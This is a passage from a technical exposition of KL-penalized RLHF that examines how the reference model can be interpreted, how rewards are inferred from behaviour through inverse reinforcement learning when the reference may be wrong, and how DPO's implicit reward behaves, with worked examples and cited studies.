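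They also concede that their account doesn't yet explain an observation by Bai and colleagues, who found that reward grows roughly as the square root of the divergence from the reference. The tilting formula explains at least part of this. If rewards under the reference have standard deviation $\sigma$, a slight tilt raises the average reward by about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a divergence of about $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain in reward is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If the rewards are normally distributed, this is exact for any tilt. This derivation uses only the formula for the optimum, so it doesn't favor any interpretation of the reference.

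A reference is a wrong prior if its probabilities do not represent what we should believe about good responses before seeing the reward, or if it already includes the reward's evidence. Resetting the reference to the current policy and training again on the same reward therefore counts the same judgments twice. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) instead counts the prior again as reward, by rewarding a base model's log-probability while penalizing divergence from that model. By the tilting formula, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. In the four-response example with $\beta=1$, this squares the reference's probabilities and reduces *bb* from 2% to 0.1%. Sharpening a model this way can be useful, but in Bayesian terms it treats the prior as new evidence.

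### The behaviour of an indifferent agent

Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017) give a third interpretation in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*. They want to infer which places in a city interest a person from that person's movements, and they interpret the passive dynamics as the movements of someone equally interested in every place. If a visitor goes to the harbour more often than such a person would, the visitor is showing an interest in it.

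The formulas are consistent with this description. If every next state is equally desirable, the optimal transitions are the passive ones, and if every response has the same reward, the tilted policy is the reference. But this holds for any reference, because the penalty makes staying at the reference optimal when all outcomes are equally good. We need independent evidence about how indifferent agents behave before we can call a particular model the behaviour of one. Kohjima and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe this baseline in the city, and they prove that behaviour alone does not determine both the baseline and the costs.

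Street layout accounts for at least part of the baseline for movement, and grammar and the subject of the prompt might play the same role for text. A pretrained model learns these constraints from text that also reflects its writers' preferences. Suppose writers use a neutral term instead of an insulting one 99% of the time to be polite, and both the reference and the fine-tuned model do the same. The log-ratio between the two models is then zero for both terms. Someone who assumed that the reference reflects no preferences would conclude that the fine-tuned model has no preference between the terms, although it avoids the insult as consistently as the writers did.

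If the reference model is viewed as passive dynamics, it is wrong when its behaviour already reflects preferences among the outcomes in question. By that standard, nearly every pretrained model is wrong about some outcomes, and a model that developers have fine-tuned on carefully chosen answers is wrong about more of them.

### An aid to optimization

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also published their argument on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, as *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. Several people replied that the penalty has no deeper meaning. One called it "an optimisation hack". Another valued the penalty because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up, but thought that developers should eventually state what they want and maximize that. A third expected to be able to remove the penalty once PPO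 was properly tuned, since PPO already limits how fast the policy changes. The later recipes for reasoning models that omit the penalty are consistent with that expectation. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the penalty as a way to stabilize training and prevent overfitting.

The two sides disagree about whether to keep the penalty if the reward and the optimizer were both perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley would keep it. They write that even if one response were the best, we would not want the model to produce only that response. They argue that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that in tasks such as translation the single most likely output is often poor. Their critics answer that if variety matters, the objective should include it. One critic compares the problem to finding the shortest path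 through a maze, where giving the exact answer is better than spreading probability over several near misses.

A better reward model isn't enough to add variety to the objective, because a reward for one response at a time can't specify a goal for the whole collection of responses. One such goal, from Korbak and colleagues, is that half of a model's outputs mention women. A KL penalty can't specify that goal either, unless the reference already has the right proportion. The need for variety is therefore a reason to specify a target distribution, but it doesn't make the pretrained model the right target.

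In the forum discussion, the authors accept that the value of staying close to human text depends on what the model is for. They suggest it may be useful only as a means for a system that makes decisions in the world, but valuable in itself for one that stores knowledge and common sense. They add that a prior protects against mistakes in the reward model, a practical reason for using one that their critics could also accept.

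If the penalty is only an aid, the reference doesn't describe anything, so developers would judge it by how useful it is, not by whether it is true. They would compare the models they get with it to the models they get with a different reference or with none.

### When a reference is misspecified

A *misspecified reference* differs from the baseline its interpretation requires, so the same model can be misspecified for one purpose and adequate for another. The earlier reference that gives a popular wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 20% is an example.

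| Interpretation | Whether the reference is misspecified |
|---|---|
| Cost of deviating | Yes, if correcting the answer does no harm. The penalty still charges 1.6 nats for always answering correctly. |
| Prior | Yes, if it represents beliefs about which answer is correct and popular answers to such questions are right less than 80% of the time. |
| Indifferent agent | No, if writers repeat the error without caring which answer they give. Yes, if they repeat it because they like it better. |
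| Aid to optimization | Not in itself. The correct answer is common enough for training to find and reinforce it. |

A developer who wants correct answers only needs to know that this reference pulls the policy toward the wrong answer. Inferring what the writers valued also requires knowing why they gave that answer, which the reference's probabilities do not show.

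## Recovering rewards from behaviour when the reference may be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards or costs from its behaviour. In most decision problems, it has no unique answer. If a commuter takes the motorway every day, we learn that no other route is better for them, but not how much worse the others are. The behaviour even fits a commuter who doesn't care which route they take.

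Linearly solvable control removes much of this ambiguity because every change to the transition probabilities incurs a known penalty. A large change therefore implies a large gain, and an observer can infer the size of the value difference from the size of the change. But the observer must know the passive dynamics the controller started from to measure that change.

### Inferring costs from transitions

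In their 2010 paper on inverse control, Dvijotham and Todorov turn this idea into an algorithm called OptV. Its inputs are a set of observed transitions and the passive dynamics $p$. OptV assumes that the agent behaves optimally, so the transition probabilities follow the formula for $u^*$ derived earlier, and the only unknowns are the values $v$. OptV looks for the values that make the observed transitions most probable, which means minimizing the negative log-likelihood

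$$L(v)=\sum_{x'}a(x')\,v(x')+\sum_x b(x)\log\sum_{x'}p(x'|x)\,e^{-v(x')}.$$

Here $a(x')$ is the number of observed transitions that end in $x'$, and $b(x)$ is the number that start in $x$. The first sum is linear in the values and the second is convex, so $L$ is convex and an optimizer cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The convexity depends on using the values as the unknowns. When Dvijotham and Todorov minimized over the desirabilities $z=e^{-v}$ instead, the search was slower and got stuck in local minima.

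The linear Bellman equation then gives the state costs directly:

$$q(x)=v(x)+\log\sum_{x'}p(x'|x)\,e^{-v(x')}.$$

OptV therefore never has to compute the optimal behaviour for a proposed cost function, which earlier IRL algorithms did repeatedly. A variant called OptQ searches over the costs themselves. It has to compute the optimal behaviour at every step and is much slower.

Suppose an observer knows that the uncontrolled coin from the first section is fair and sees 27 heads in 100 tosses. The maximum-likelihood estimate is that the value of heads exceeds that of tails by $\log(73/27) \approx 0.99$. The true difference in state cost was 1.

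Dvijotham and Todorov compared OptV with three earlier algorithms on the grid world described above, in which moves sometimes go astray. They gave every algorithm the exact visit frequencies of the optimal policy, equivalent to unlimited data. OptV was the fastest at every grid size, and its values closely resembled the true ones even though the behaviour came from an ordinary MDP. Two of the earlier algorithms, unlike OptV, recovered the optimal policy exactly, but they gave no cost function. The third gave a cost function, but it implied values quite different from the correct ones.

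They also tested OptV on a pendulum that had to reach a nearly upright position at low speed. Given the optimal transition probabilities, OptV recovered the optimal policy with a relative error below one part in a billion. Its average cost was 13.06, compared with 41.15 and 57.21 for two of the earlier algorithms. The test favoured OptV because the pendulum problem was linearly solvable and the earlier algorithms had to work with a coarse set of 10 or 70 actions.

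Limited data made the problem harder. In a related task, the pendulum had to keep swinging at a constant speed, and OptV had only 12,000 transitions to learn from. It did poorly when it estimated a separate value for every state, but it recovered the value function quite accurately when it built the function from ten adjustable bell-shaped curves.

In the pendulum tests, OptV used the true passive dynamics. The results therefore show how well it infers costs from a correct reference, but provide little evidence of its accuracy with a wrong one.

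### The reference in maximum entropy methods

Many IRL methods never mention passive dynamics. The best known is maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It looks for the most random distribution over trajectories that still visits each state as often as the demonstrators did. The solution has the form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T\,|\,x_0)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_t q(x_t)\Big).$$

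Dvijotham and Todorov compared maximum entropy IRL with linearly solvable control, where the optimal probability of a trajectory also depends on its probability under the passive dynamics. The two are identical if the passive dynamics give every trajectory the same probability. Maximum entropy IRL therefore solves the inverse problem for an agent whose uncontrolled behaviour is uniformly random. Before this result, it was unclear whether the method was the inverse of any control problem.

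The match needs a small correction when some states have more possible next states than others. At a state with $k$ possible next states, uniform passive dynamics multiply the trajectory's probability by $1/k$, which is equivalent to adding $\log k$ to the state's cost. On a grid with diagonal moves, a square in the middle has eight neighbours and a corner has three, so the correction is larger in the middle by $\log(8/3)$, or about 0.98.

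Dvijotham and Todorov consider the assumption of uniform passive dynamics a particular problem for physical systems, whose uncontrolled motion is often useful. For example, gravity swings the legs of some walking machines. An observer who assumed uniform passive dynamics would attribute the swing to the machine's cost function.

### How a wrong reference changes the inferred reward

For language models, we can calculate the error exactly. Suppose a policy is optimal for reward $r$ and reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but the observer believes that the reference is $\tilde\pi$. The observer will infer the reward for which the observed policy is a tilted version of $\tilde\pi$:

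$$\tilde r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\tilde\pi(y|x)}+\text{constant}.$$

Substituting the tilting formula for $\pi^*$ and comparing two responses to the same prompt gives

$$\tilde r(y_1)-\tilde r(y_2)=r(y_1)-r(y_2)+\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\tilde\pi(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\tilde\pi(y_2)}\Big].$$

If the assumed reference gives a response too low a probability, the observer infers too high a reward for it. A tenfold error in the assumed reference odds between two responses shifts the inferred difference in their rewards by $2.3\beta$. This shift doesn't depend on the true rewards, and collecting more behaviour doesn't reduce it.

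The shift matters less when $\beta$ is small compared with the reward differences, because the policy then depends mostly on the reward. A wrong estimate of $\beta$ is a milder problem than a wrong reference, which can reverse the ranking of rewards. If the reference is correct, a wrong $\beta$ scales all reward differences by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

In the four-response example, $\beta=1$ and only *bb* has a nonzero reward. The table shows the rewards that observers with different references would infer from the optimal policy, with the reward of *aa* set to zero.

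| Response | Observed probability | True reward | Inferred with a uniform reference | Inferred with a reference that overestimates *bb* | Inferred with the observed policy as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.290 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *ab* | 0.290 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *ba* | 0.130 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.12 | 0 |
| *bb* | 0.290 | 3.00 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

An observer with a uniform reference concludes that *aa* and *bb* are equally good, although their rewards differ by $\log 20$, about 3.0. The same observer concludes that *ba* is worse than *aa*, although their rewards are equal. The reference that overestimates *bb* is correct except that it gives a second *b* a probability of 20% instead of 10%, which doubles the probability of *bb* and reduces its inferred reward by $\log 2$, about 0.69.

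Each inferred reward reproduces the observed policy exactly when we combine it with the reference used to infer it, because any error in the reward cancels the error in the reference. The errors no longer cancel if the reference or the penalty strength changes. If a developer uses the reward inferred with the uniform reference to fine-tune the actual reference model, the resulting model writes *bb* only 2% of the time. If the developer instead repeats the original training with half the penalty strength, the true probability of *bb* rises to 89%, but the observer who assumed the uniform reference predicts 31%.

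### Inferring the passive dynamics too

As noted earlier, Kohjima and colleagues proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both the passive dynamics and the costs. They take any linearly solvable problem and construct another with the same optimal behaviour, in which every state cost is zero and the passive dynamics are the optimal transitions of the old problem. With no costs to avoid, the new agent follows its passive dynamics and so behaves like the original one. The last column of the table applies this construction to text.

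The zero-cost problem is only one of many alternatives. A coin that lands heads 27% of the time is consistent with all of these:

| Uncontrolled probability of heads | State cost of heads | Attitude to heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Dislike |
| 27% | 0 | Indifference |
| 12% | −1 | Liking |

Kohjima and colleagues find this ambiguity unacceptable because costs describe what the agent wants, while passive dynamics describe how it can move. They address it by observing several agents that share passive dynamics but have different costs. They also place prior distributions on the values and the passive dynamics, and estimate the strength of these priors from the data.

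They tested the method on GPS records from drivers using a navigation app in the Minato-Mirai district of Yokohama. They treated three periods of the day as three agents on the same street network. The method predicted the drivers' movements on a later day better than OptV with uniform passive dynamics did.

This is evidence that learning the passive dynamics improves predictions. It doesn't show that the method correctly separated the drivers' preferences from the street layout, because many different separations imply the same movements. In a simulated grid world, the estimates did approach the true costs and passive dynamics as the data grew. However, the true passive dynamics there were uniform, and the prior also favours uniform ones, so the simulation doesn't test whether the method would find passive dynamics that are unlikely under the prior.

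Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a still broader problem, in which the observed behaviour may not be optimal and the observer is unsure which states and actions exist. They assume that the true states and actions belong to given sets. As in the work on Yokohama, information from outside the observed behaviour narrows the possible answers.

### Testing a reference against behaviour

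Some wrong references are detectable. To explain the observed transitions, an alternative reference $\tilde p$ must satisfy

$$\tilde p(x'|x)\propto u^*(x'|x)\,e^{f(x')}$$

for some function $f$ of the destination. The observer can choose one number for each destination, but has to use the same number wherever the agent comes from. This restricts the reference if several states lead to the same destinations.

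Suppose a north junction and a south junction each lead to both the harbour and the station. Drivers without a preference choose the harbour over the station with odds of 1 to 1 from the north and 1 to 3 from the south. If a driver finds the harbour three times as desirable as the station, that driver's odds are 3 to 1 from the north and 1 to 1 from the south. The preference triples the odds at both junctions, so the odds from the north remain three times those from the south.

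This ratio between the two odds is called a *cross-ratio*. In general, if states $x_1$ and $x_2$ share the destinations $y_1$ and $y_2$, then

$$\frac{u^*(y_1|x_1)\,u^*(y_2|x_2)}{u^*(y_2|x_1)\,u^*(y_1|x_2)}=\frac{p(y_1|x_1)\,p(y_2|x_2)}{p(y_2|x_1)\,p(y_1|x_2)}.$$

The desirabilities cancel, so the cross-ratio is the same with and without control. A uniform reference implies a cross-ratio of 1, and enough observations of the driver would rule out that reference. The test cannot detect an error that multiplies the harbour's odds by the same factor at both junctions, because a preference for the harbour would have the same effect.

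OptV doesn't use this information. Its likelihood depends on how often the agent leaves and reaches each state, but not on how often it moves from one particular state to another. Those transition counts appear only in a term containing $\log p$, which Dvijotham and Todorov drop because it is constant when the passive dynamics are known. They suggest that later work could use the term to learn the passive dynamics under additional assumptions.

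For text, the cross-ratio test is unavailable because the states form a tree. Each prefix can be reached from only one shorter prefix, so no two prefixes share a next state. The observer can then choose a separate number for every transition, which is enough to make any reference fit. Take any policy $\pi$ and any reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that both give every response a positive probability, and define

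$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Tilting the reference by this reward gives $\pi$, so $\pi$ is optimal. Even with unlimited text from one policy, we therefore cannot show that an assumed reference is wrong.

An assumption about the reward can make the test possible again. If we assume that a writer prefers "colour" to "color" equally strongly in every sentence, and that the spelling doesn't affect the rest of the text, then the writer's odds of using "colour" should be higher than the reference's by the same factor in every sentence. If the factor varies, either the reference or the assumption is wrong. The assumption treats each spelling as leading to the same destination in every sentence, as the roads from the two junctions do.

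### Which token earned the reward

Even with the correct reference, we may not be able to tell from text where in a response the reward arises. Dvijotham and Todorov say that the policy determines the costs uniquely in linearly solvable problems, but their formulas imply that this requires different states to share enough possible next states. The transitions out of one state show only the relative values of its next states. When states share next states, these comparisons can be linked, and enough links determine all the values up to a single constant. Text prefixes form a tree, so different prefixes share no next states and their comparisons cannot be linked.

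To see what remains undetermined, let $r(s,a)$ be a reward for writing token $a$ after prefix $s$. The optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}=r(s,a)+V(sa)-V(s).$$

We can assign any number $c(s)$ to each unfinished prefix $s$, with $c=0$ for finished responses. Adding $c(s)-c(sa)$ to each token's reward and $c(s)$ to each prefix's value leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The total reward of every response to the prompt $x$ changes by the same amount, $c(x)$, so the optimal policy stays the same.

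In the four-response example, the model could receive the whole reward of 3.00 for *bb* at the last token. Or it could get 1 for starting with *b*, then lose 1 if it writes *a* next or gain 2.00 more if it writes *b*. The totals are the same, so the optimal policies are identical, and an observer cannot tell whether starting with *b* was rewarding in itself or only made a later reward possible.

If we know that the reward comes only at the end, the only remaining ambiguity is a constant for each prompt. The numbers $c(s)$ must then be equal for all unfinished prefixes, because any difference would create a reward along the way. Classical RLHF gives rewards only at the end, but the motives of human writers may not fit this pattern, since a writer can enjoy a phrase regardless of what follows it.

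### Comparing several policies

A second policy can provide information that no amount of text from the first one would. Suppose two policies are optimal for different rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, with the same reference and penalty strength. Dividing one tilting formula by the other gives

$$r_1(x,y)-r_2(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_1(y|x)}{\pi_2(y|x)}+\text{constant}.$$

The reference cancels, so the observer can find how the two rewards differ without knowing the reference. Suppose a second policy in the four-response example gets a reward of $\log 2$ for *ba* and nothing for the other responses. It writes *bb* 1.7% of the time and *aa* 33.9% of the time, while the first policy writes each of them 29% of the time. The log-ratio of the first policy's probability to the second's is 3.00 higher for *bb* than for *aa*, which is the correct difference between the two rewards for *bb*.

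The comparison doesn't show whether the first policy gains from *bb* or the second one loses from it. The Yokohama method has the same limit. Observing several agents with the same passive dynamics shows how their values differ, but any part their values share could equally belong to the passive dynamics. The method has to rely on its prior distributions to separate the two.

The cancellation also requires equal penalty strengths. If they differ, $\beta_1\log\pi_1-\beta_2\log\pi_2$ equals the reward difference plus $(\beta_1-\beta_2)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, up to a constant, so the observer needs the reference again.

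In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also base rewards on differences between policies. They pretrain a reward model to measure these differences, then use it to guide training toward a target policy. Their method doesn't recover the reward that the target policy was optimized for, so it avoids the identification problem.

Policies trained on the same reward with different penalty strengths can reveal even more. For any two responses, the tilting formula gives

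$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1|x)}{\pi_\beta(y_2|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The log-odds are linear in $1/\beta$, with the reward difference as the slope and the reference's log-odds as the intercept. Observing behaviour at two known penalty strengths therefore identifies both the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and the reference.

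In the four-response example, *bb* and *aa* are equally likely under the optimal policy at $\beta=1$, so their log-odds are zero. At $\beta=0.5$, *bb* is 20 times as likely as *aa*, so the log-odds are 3.00. The slope against $1/\beta$ is therefore 3.00, which is the true reward difference. The intercept is −3.00, which matches the reference model, where *bb* is one twentieth as likely as *aa*.

A third penalty strength provides a check, because its point should fall on the same line as the other two. It could miss the line if the policies had different references or if training stopped short of the optimum. Small errors matter more when the penalty strengths are close together. With $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, the values of $1/\beta$ differ by only 0.11, and dividing by this gap to get the slope multiplies any error in the difference between the log-odds by nine.

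A developer can run such an experiment but will usually know the reference already. For people who write web pages, the penalty strength is unknown, and nobody can ask them to write a page again with a weaker one.

### Rewards from a pretrained model's logits

Several researchers nevertheless infer rewards from a single pretrained model. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) shows that ordinary next-token training already solves an IRL problem. It computes token rewards from the logits as described earlier, and notes that they have the ambiguity derived above.

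Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, develop the same idea for large language models and call the result the *endogenous reward*. They start from an IRL method that seeks the Q-function maximizing

$$\sum_{(s,a)}\Big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}\Big]$$

over the tokens in a set of demonstrations, where $\alpha$ is the strength of an entropy bonus. Dividing each term by $\alpha$ turns it into the log-probability of a token under a model with logits $Q/\alpha$. Next-token training maximizes exactly this, so its logits solve the IRL problem. For a whole response, this gives the reward formula from the previous section: $\alpha$ times the response's log-probability, plus a constant for each prompt.

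This is the inference with a uniform reference from the table. Li and colleagues assume that demonstrators maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, which implies that demonstrators without a reward would write uniformly random strings. If their behaviour without a reward follows a different distribution, the endogenous reward includes $\alpha$ times the log-probability under that distribution. *LC-ERD* makes the same assumption because it also starts from maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

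Li and colleagues prove two guarantees that depend on it. The first is that, for any two responses of length $H$, the preference probabilities implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability under the demonstrators. For 100-token responses with $\alpha=1$, the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.02, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

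A perfect model doesn't solve the problem of the reference. If a model exactly reproduced the optimal policy in the four-response example, $\varepsilon$ would be zero, but the endogenous reward would still be the same for *aa* and *bb*. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the demonstrator's reference is not uniform.

The other guarantee covers a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. The bound on its shortfall from the demonstrators grows in proportion to the length of the response, whereas the bound for the original model grows with the square of the length. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to preventing errors from accumulating from token to token. The policy maximizes the endogenous reward without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, so it always writes a response to which the original model assigns the highest probability. In the four-response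 example, it could always write *aa*, which has a reward of zero, while the demonstrator's average reward is 0.87.

The experiments show that log-probabilities can still be useful scores. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, Li and colleagues compared the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with trained reward models and with methods that prompt the same Qwen model to judge the responses. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the endogenous reward, the best trained reward model and the best prompted method.

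| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard comparisons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matched the best trained model on average because of its large lead on chat. The Skywork model was better in the other three subject areas. On hard comparisons, both did about as well as guessing. The Qwen model had already been through instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone produces a reward this accurate.

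For the experiments, Li and colleagues also changed the scoring formula to give later tokens less weight, reasoning that early tokens influence what follows. On RM-Bench, the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches 3% of its initial value, at about the fiftieth token. With unequal weights, the prefix values no longer cancel in the sum of token rewards. Those values depend on the constants added to the logits, which next-token training leaves undetermined. The score that performed well therefore has a component that the theory doesn't explain, and the experiments don't measure how much it contributed.

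Another test used prompts describing what readers want in four fields: academia, business, literature and art, and entertainment. Each prompt gave the highest accuracy on preferences from its own field. The model picked the preferred academic answer 77% of the time with the academic prompt, compared with 30% with the entertainment prompt. Because the score responds to instructions, it is more useful as a reward, but it reflects what is likely after a particular prompt and so cannot be a single set of values that the model learned from its training data.

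In the reinforcement learning test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on its own endogenous reward, with a KL penalty of strength 0.01. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In one example, the original model wrote Python code partway through its solution and got the wrong answer, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. Favouring text that was already likely could produce such an improvement by removing digressions, even if likelihood doesn't measure what mathematicians value. The reported results compare the trained model only with the original, so they can't show whether the improvement came from removing digressions or from a reward that measures what mathematicians value.

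Li and colleagues describe their experiments as initial and warn that the method could amplify a model's biases. The model might assign high reward to statements that fit its training data but are false or harmful. They suggest correcting this with occasional human feedback or rule-based checks. In their theory, repeating the procedure on the improved policy adds nothing, because that policy is already optimal for the reward they would extract from it.

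Some methods use the probability of a single token as the reward, rather than the likelihood of the whole response. A generative verifier is prompted with a question, an answer and an instruction to judge whether the answer is correct, and the reward is the probability of "Yes". *TOPReward* (2026) prompts a vision-language model with a video of a robot and the question of whether the robot has completed its task, and uses the log-probability of "True" as the reward. A response doesn't score highly under these methods just because its wording is common, since each method scores the same token every time.

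Li and colleagues present generative verifiers as a special case of their theory, but the theory determines rewards only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. A verifier puts each answer it evaluates into a different prompt, so the constants differ and the theory doesn't justify comparing the scores. Such methods therefore have to be justified by their results. *TOPReward* chose the token "True" after finding that its average probability differed most between successful and failed attempts.

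## Rewards learned from comparisons by direct preference optimization

An agent's behaviour depends on both its reward and its reference, so assuming the wrong reference distorts the reward we infer from its behaviour. Comparisons avoid this problem because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's choice between two answers depends only on the answers' rewards, not on how likely a model is to write them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on such choices without fitting a separate reward model. DPO still uses a reference, but in the ideal case a wrong reference distorts the policy and leaves the learned reward correct.

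### Turning the tilted policy into a loss

Taking the logarithm of the tilting formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Developers therefore don't have to estimate $Z(x)$, which can take a great many samples.

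Let $y_w$ be the answer a person chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The *implicit reward* of a policy $\pi_\theta$ is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, and the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the loss developers use to train an ordinary reward model, with a log-ratio in place of the reward network's output. Minimizing it requires only a fixed set of comparisons and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the answers. The policy does not have to generate text during training.

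For a single comparison, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big].$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight equal to $\beta$ times the probability of the opposite choice under the current implicit reward. That probability is one half at the start, when the policy equals the reference and every implicit reward is zero. It falls to 0.05 once the chosen answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected answer's. In the original experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

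The implicit reward of an answer is a sum of log-ratios over its tokens, so it gives each token a score. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job negotiation and inserted a higher salary and a more senior position. The token scores identified both false statements and changed little elsewhere. This is a qualitative result from a few examples, but it suggests that comparisons between whole answers can teach a model which words matter. Such comparisons still can't determine token rewards uniquely, for the reasons given in the previous section.

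### The ideal case

Suppose the policy can represent any distribution, and people have compared every pair of answers an unlimited number of times, choosing according to the Bradley–Terry formula with reward $r$. The loss on a pair is lowest when the probability implied by the policy equals the actual frequency of the choice. This happens when

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

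If the reference gives every answer a positive probability, the reference tilted by $r$ is the only policy that satisfies this equation for all pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves more generally that log-ratios to any such reference can represent every Bradley–Terry reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The implicit reward is therefore correct even if the reference is wrong.

An error in the reference does affect the policy, even though it doesn't affect the reward. If a developer uses $\tilde\pi$ when they should have used $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the trained policy is $\tilde\pi$ tilted by the correct reward. A tenfold error in the reference's odds between two answers becomes a tenfold error in the policy's odds for any $\beta$, and more comparisons don't reduce it.

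The four-response example shows how learning from comparisons differs from inference from demonstrations. The table gives the rewards of *bb* relative to *aa*, and the true value is 3.00. The demonstrations come from the optimal policy.

| Reference used | Reward inferred from demonstrations | Reward inferred from comparisons | Probability of *bb* after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.00 | 3.00 | 29% |
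| Gives *bb* twice its correct probability | 2.30 | 3.00 | 45% |
| Uniform | 0 | 3.00 | 87% |

In learning from either demonstrations or comparisons, the reward has to equal $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference, up to a constant. Demonstrations determine the policy, so an error in the reference causes an error in the inferred reward. With comparisons, the same error causes an error in the policy instead, because the data determine the reward.

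A developer who discovers the error later can therefore correct it without new comparisons. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\tilde\pi$ contains the correct reward, so multiplying the right reference by this ratio and renormalizing gives the policy that DPO should have produced. The denominator must be the reference used in training, because measuring the log-ratio against any other model brings back the reward shift derived for demonstrations.

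Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that the implicit reward is undefined for answers with zero probability under the reference model and poorly calibrated for answers with very low probability.

Limited data cause a different problem. If a pair of answers appears only once in the dataset, the same answer wins every recorded comparison of that pair, so the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows without limit. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that implicit rewards do tend toward infinity, often leaving even the chosen answers with almost no probability. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, replaces the infinite target with a fixed gap by using a squared loss.

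People's choices might also reflect something other than reward. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge a partial solution by where they expect it to lead and by what its writer could have done instead. They replace reward with negative regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable value. Their formula contains DPO's log-ratio minus a term that measures how far the writer's policy is from the optimal one. If they are right, the ordinary implicit reward mixes the quality of a step with assumptions about who will continue it. Their argument is most convincing for unfinished reasoning, because a finished answer has no continuation to anticipate.

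### A policy that cannot express the reward

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent every distribution over them. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out what DPO does when no policy the model can represent has the right implicit reward.

Let $n(y_1,y_2)$ be the number of times people compared $y_1$ with $y_2$, and let $P_r$ be the probability of choosing $y_1$ under reward $r$. With unlimited data in these proportions, DPO finds the implicit reward $\hat r$ that minimizes

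$$\sum_{y_1,y_2}n(y_1,y_2)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_r(y_1\succ y_2)\,\|\,P_{\hat r}(y_1\succ y_2)\big)$$

among those the policy class can express. (With several prompts, the sum also runs over prompts.) Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards. If the true reward is in the set, DPO finds it, and the counts make no difference. Otherwise DPO must accept errors on some pairs, and it puts them where people made few comparisons.

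Their counterexample has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so $a_2$ is the best and $a_3$ the worst. The policy has one parameter:

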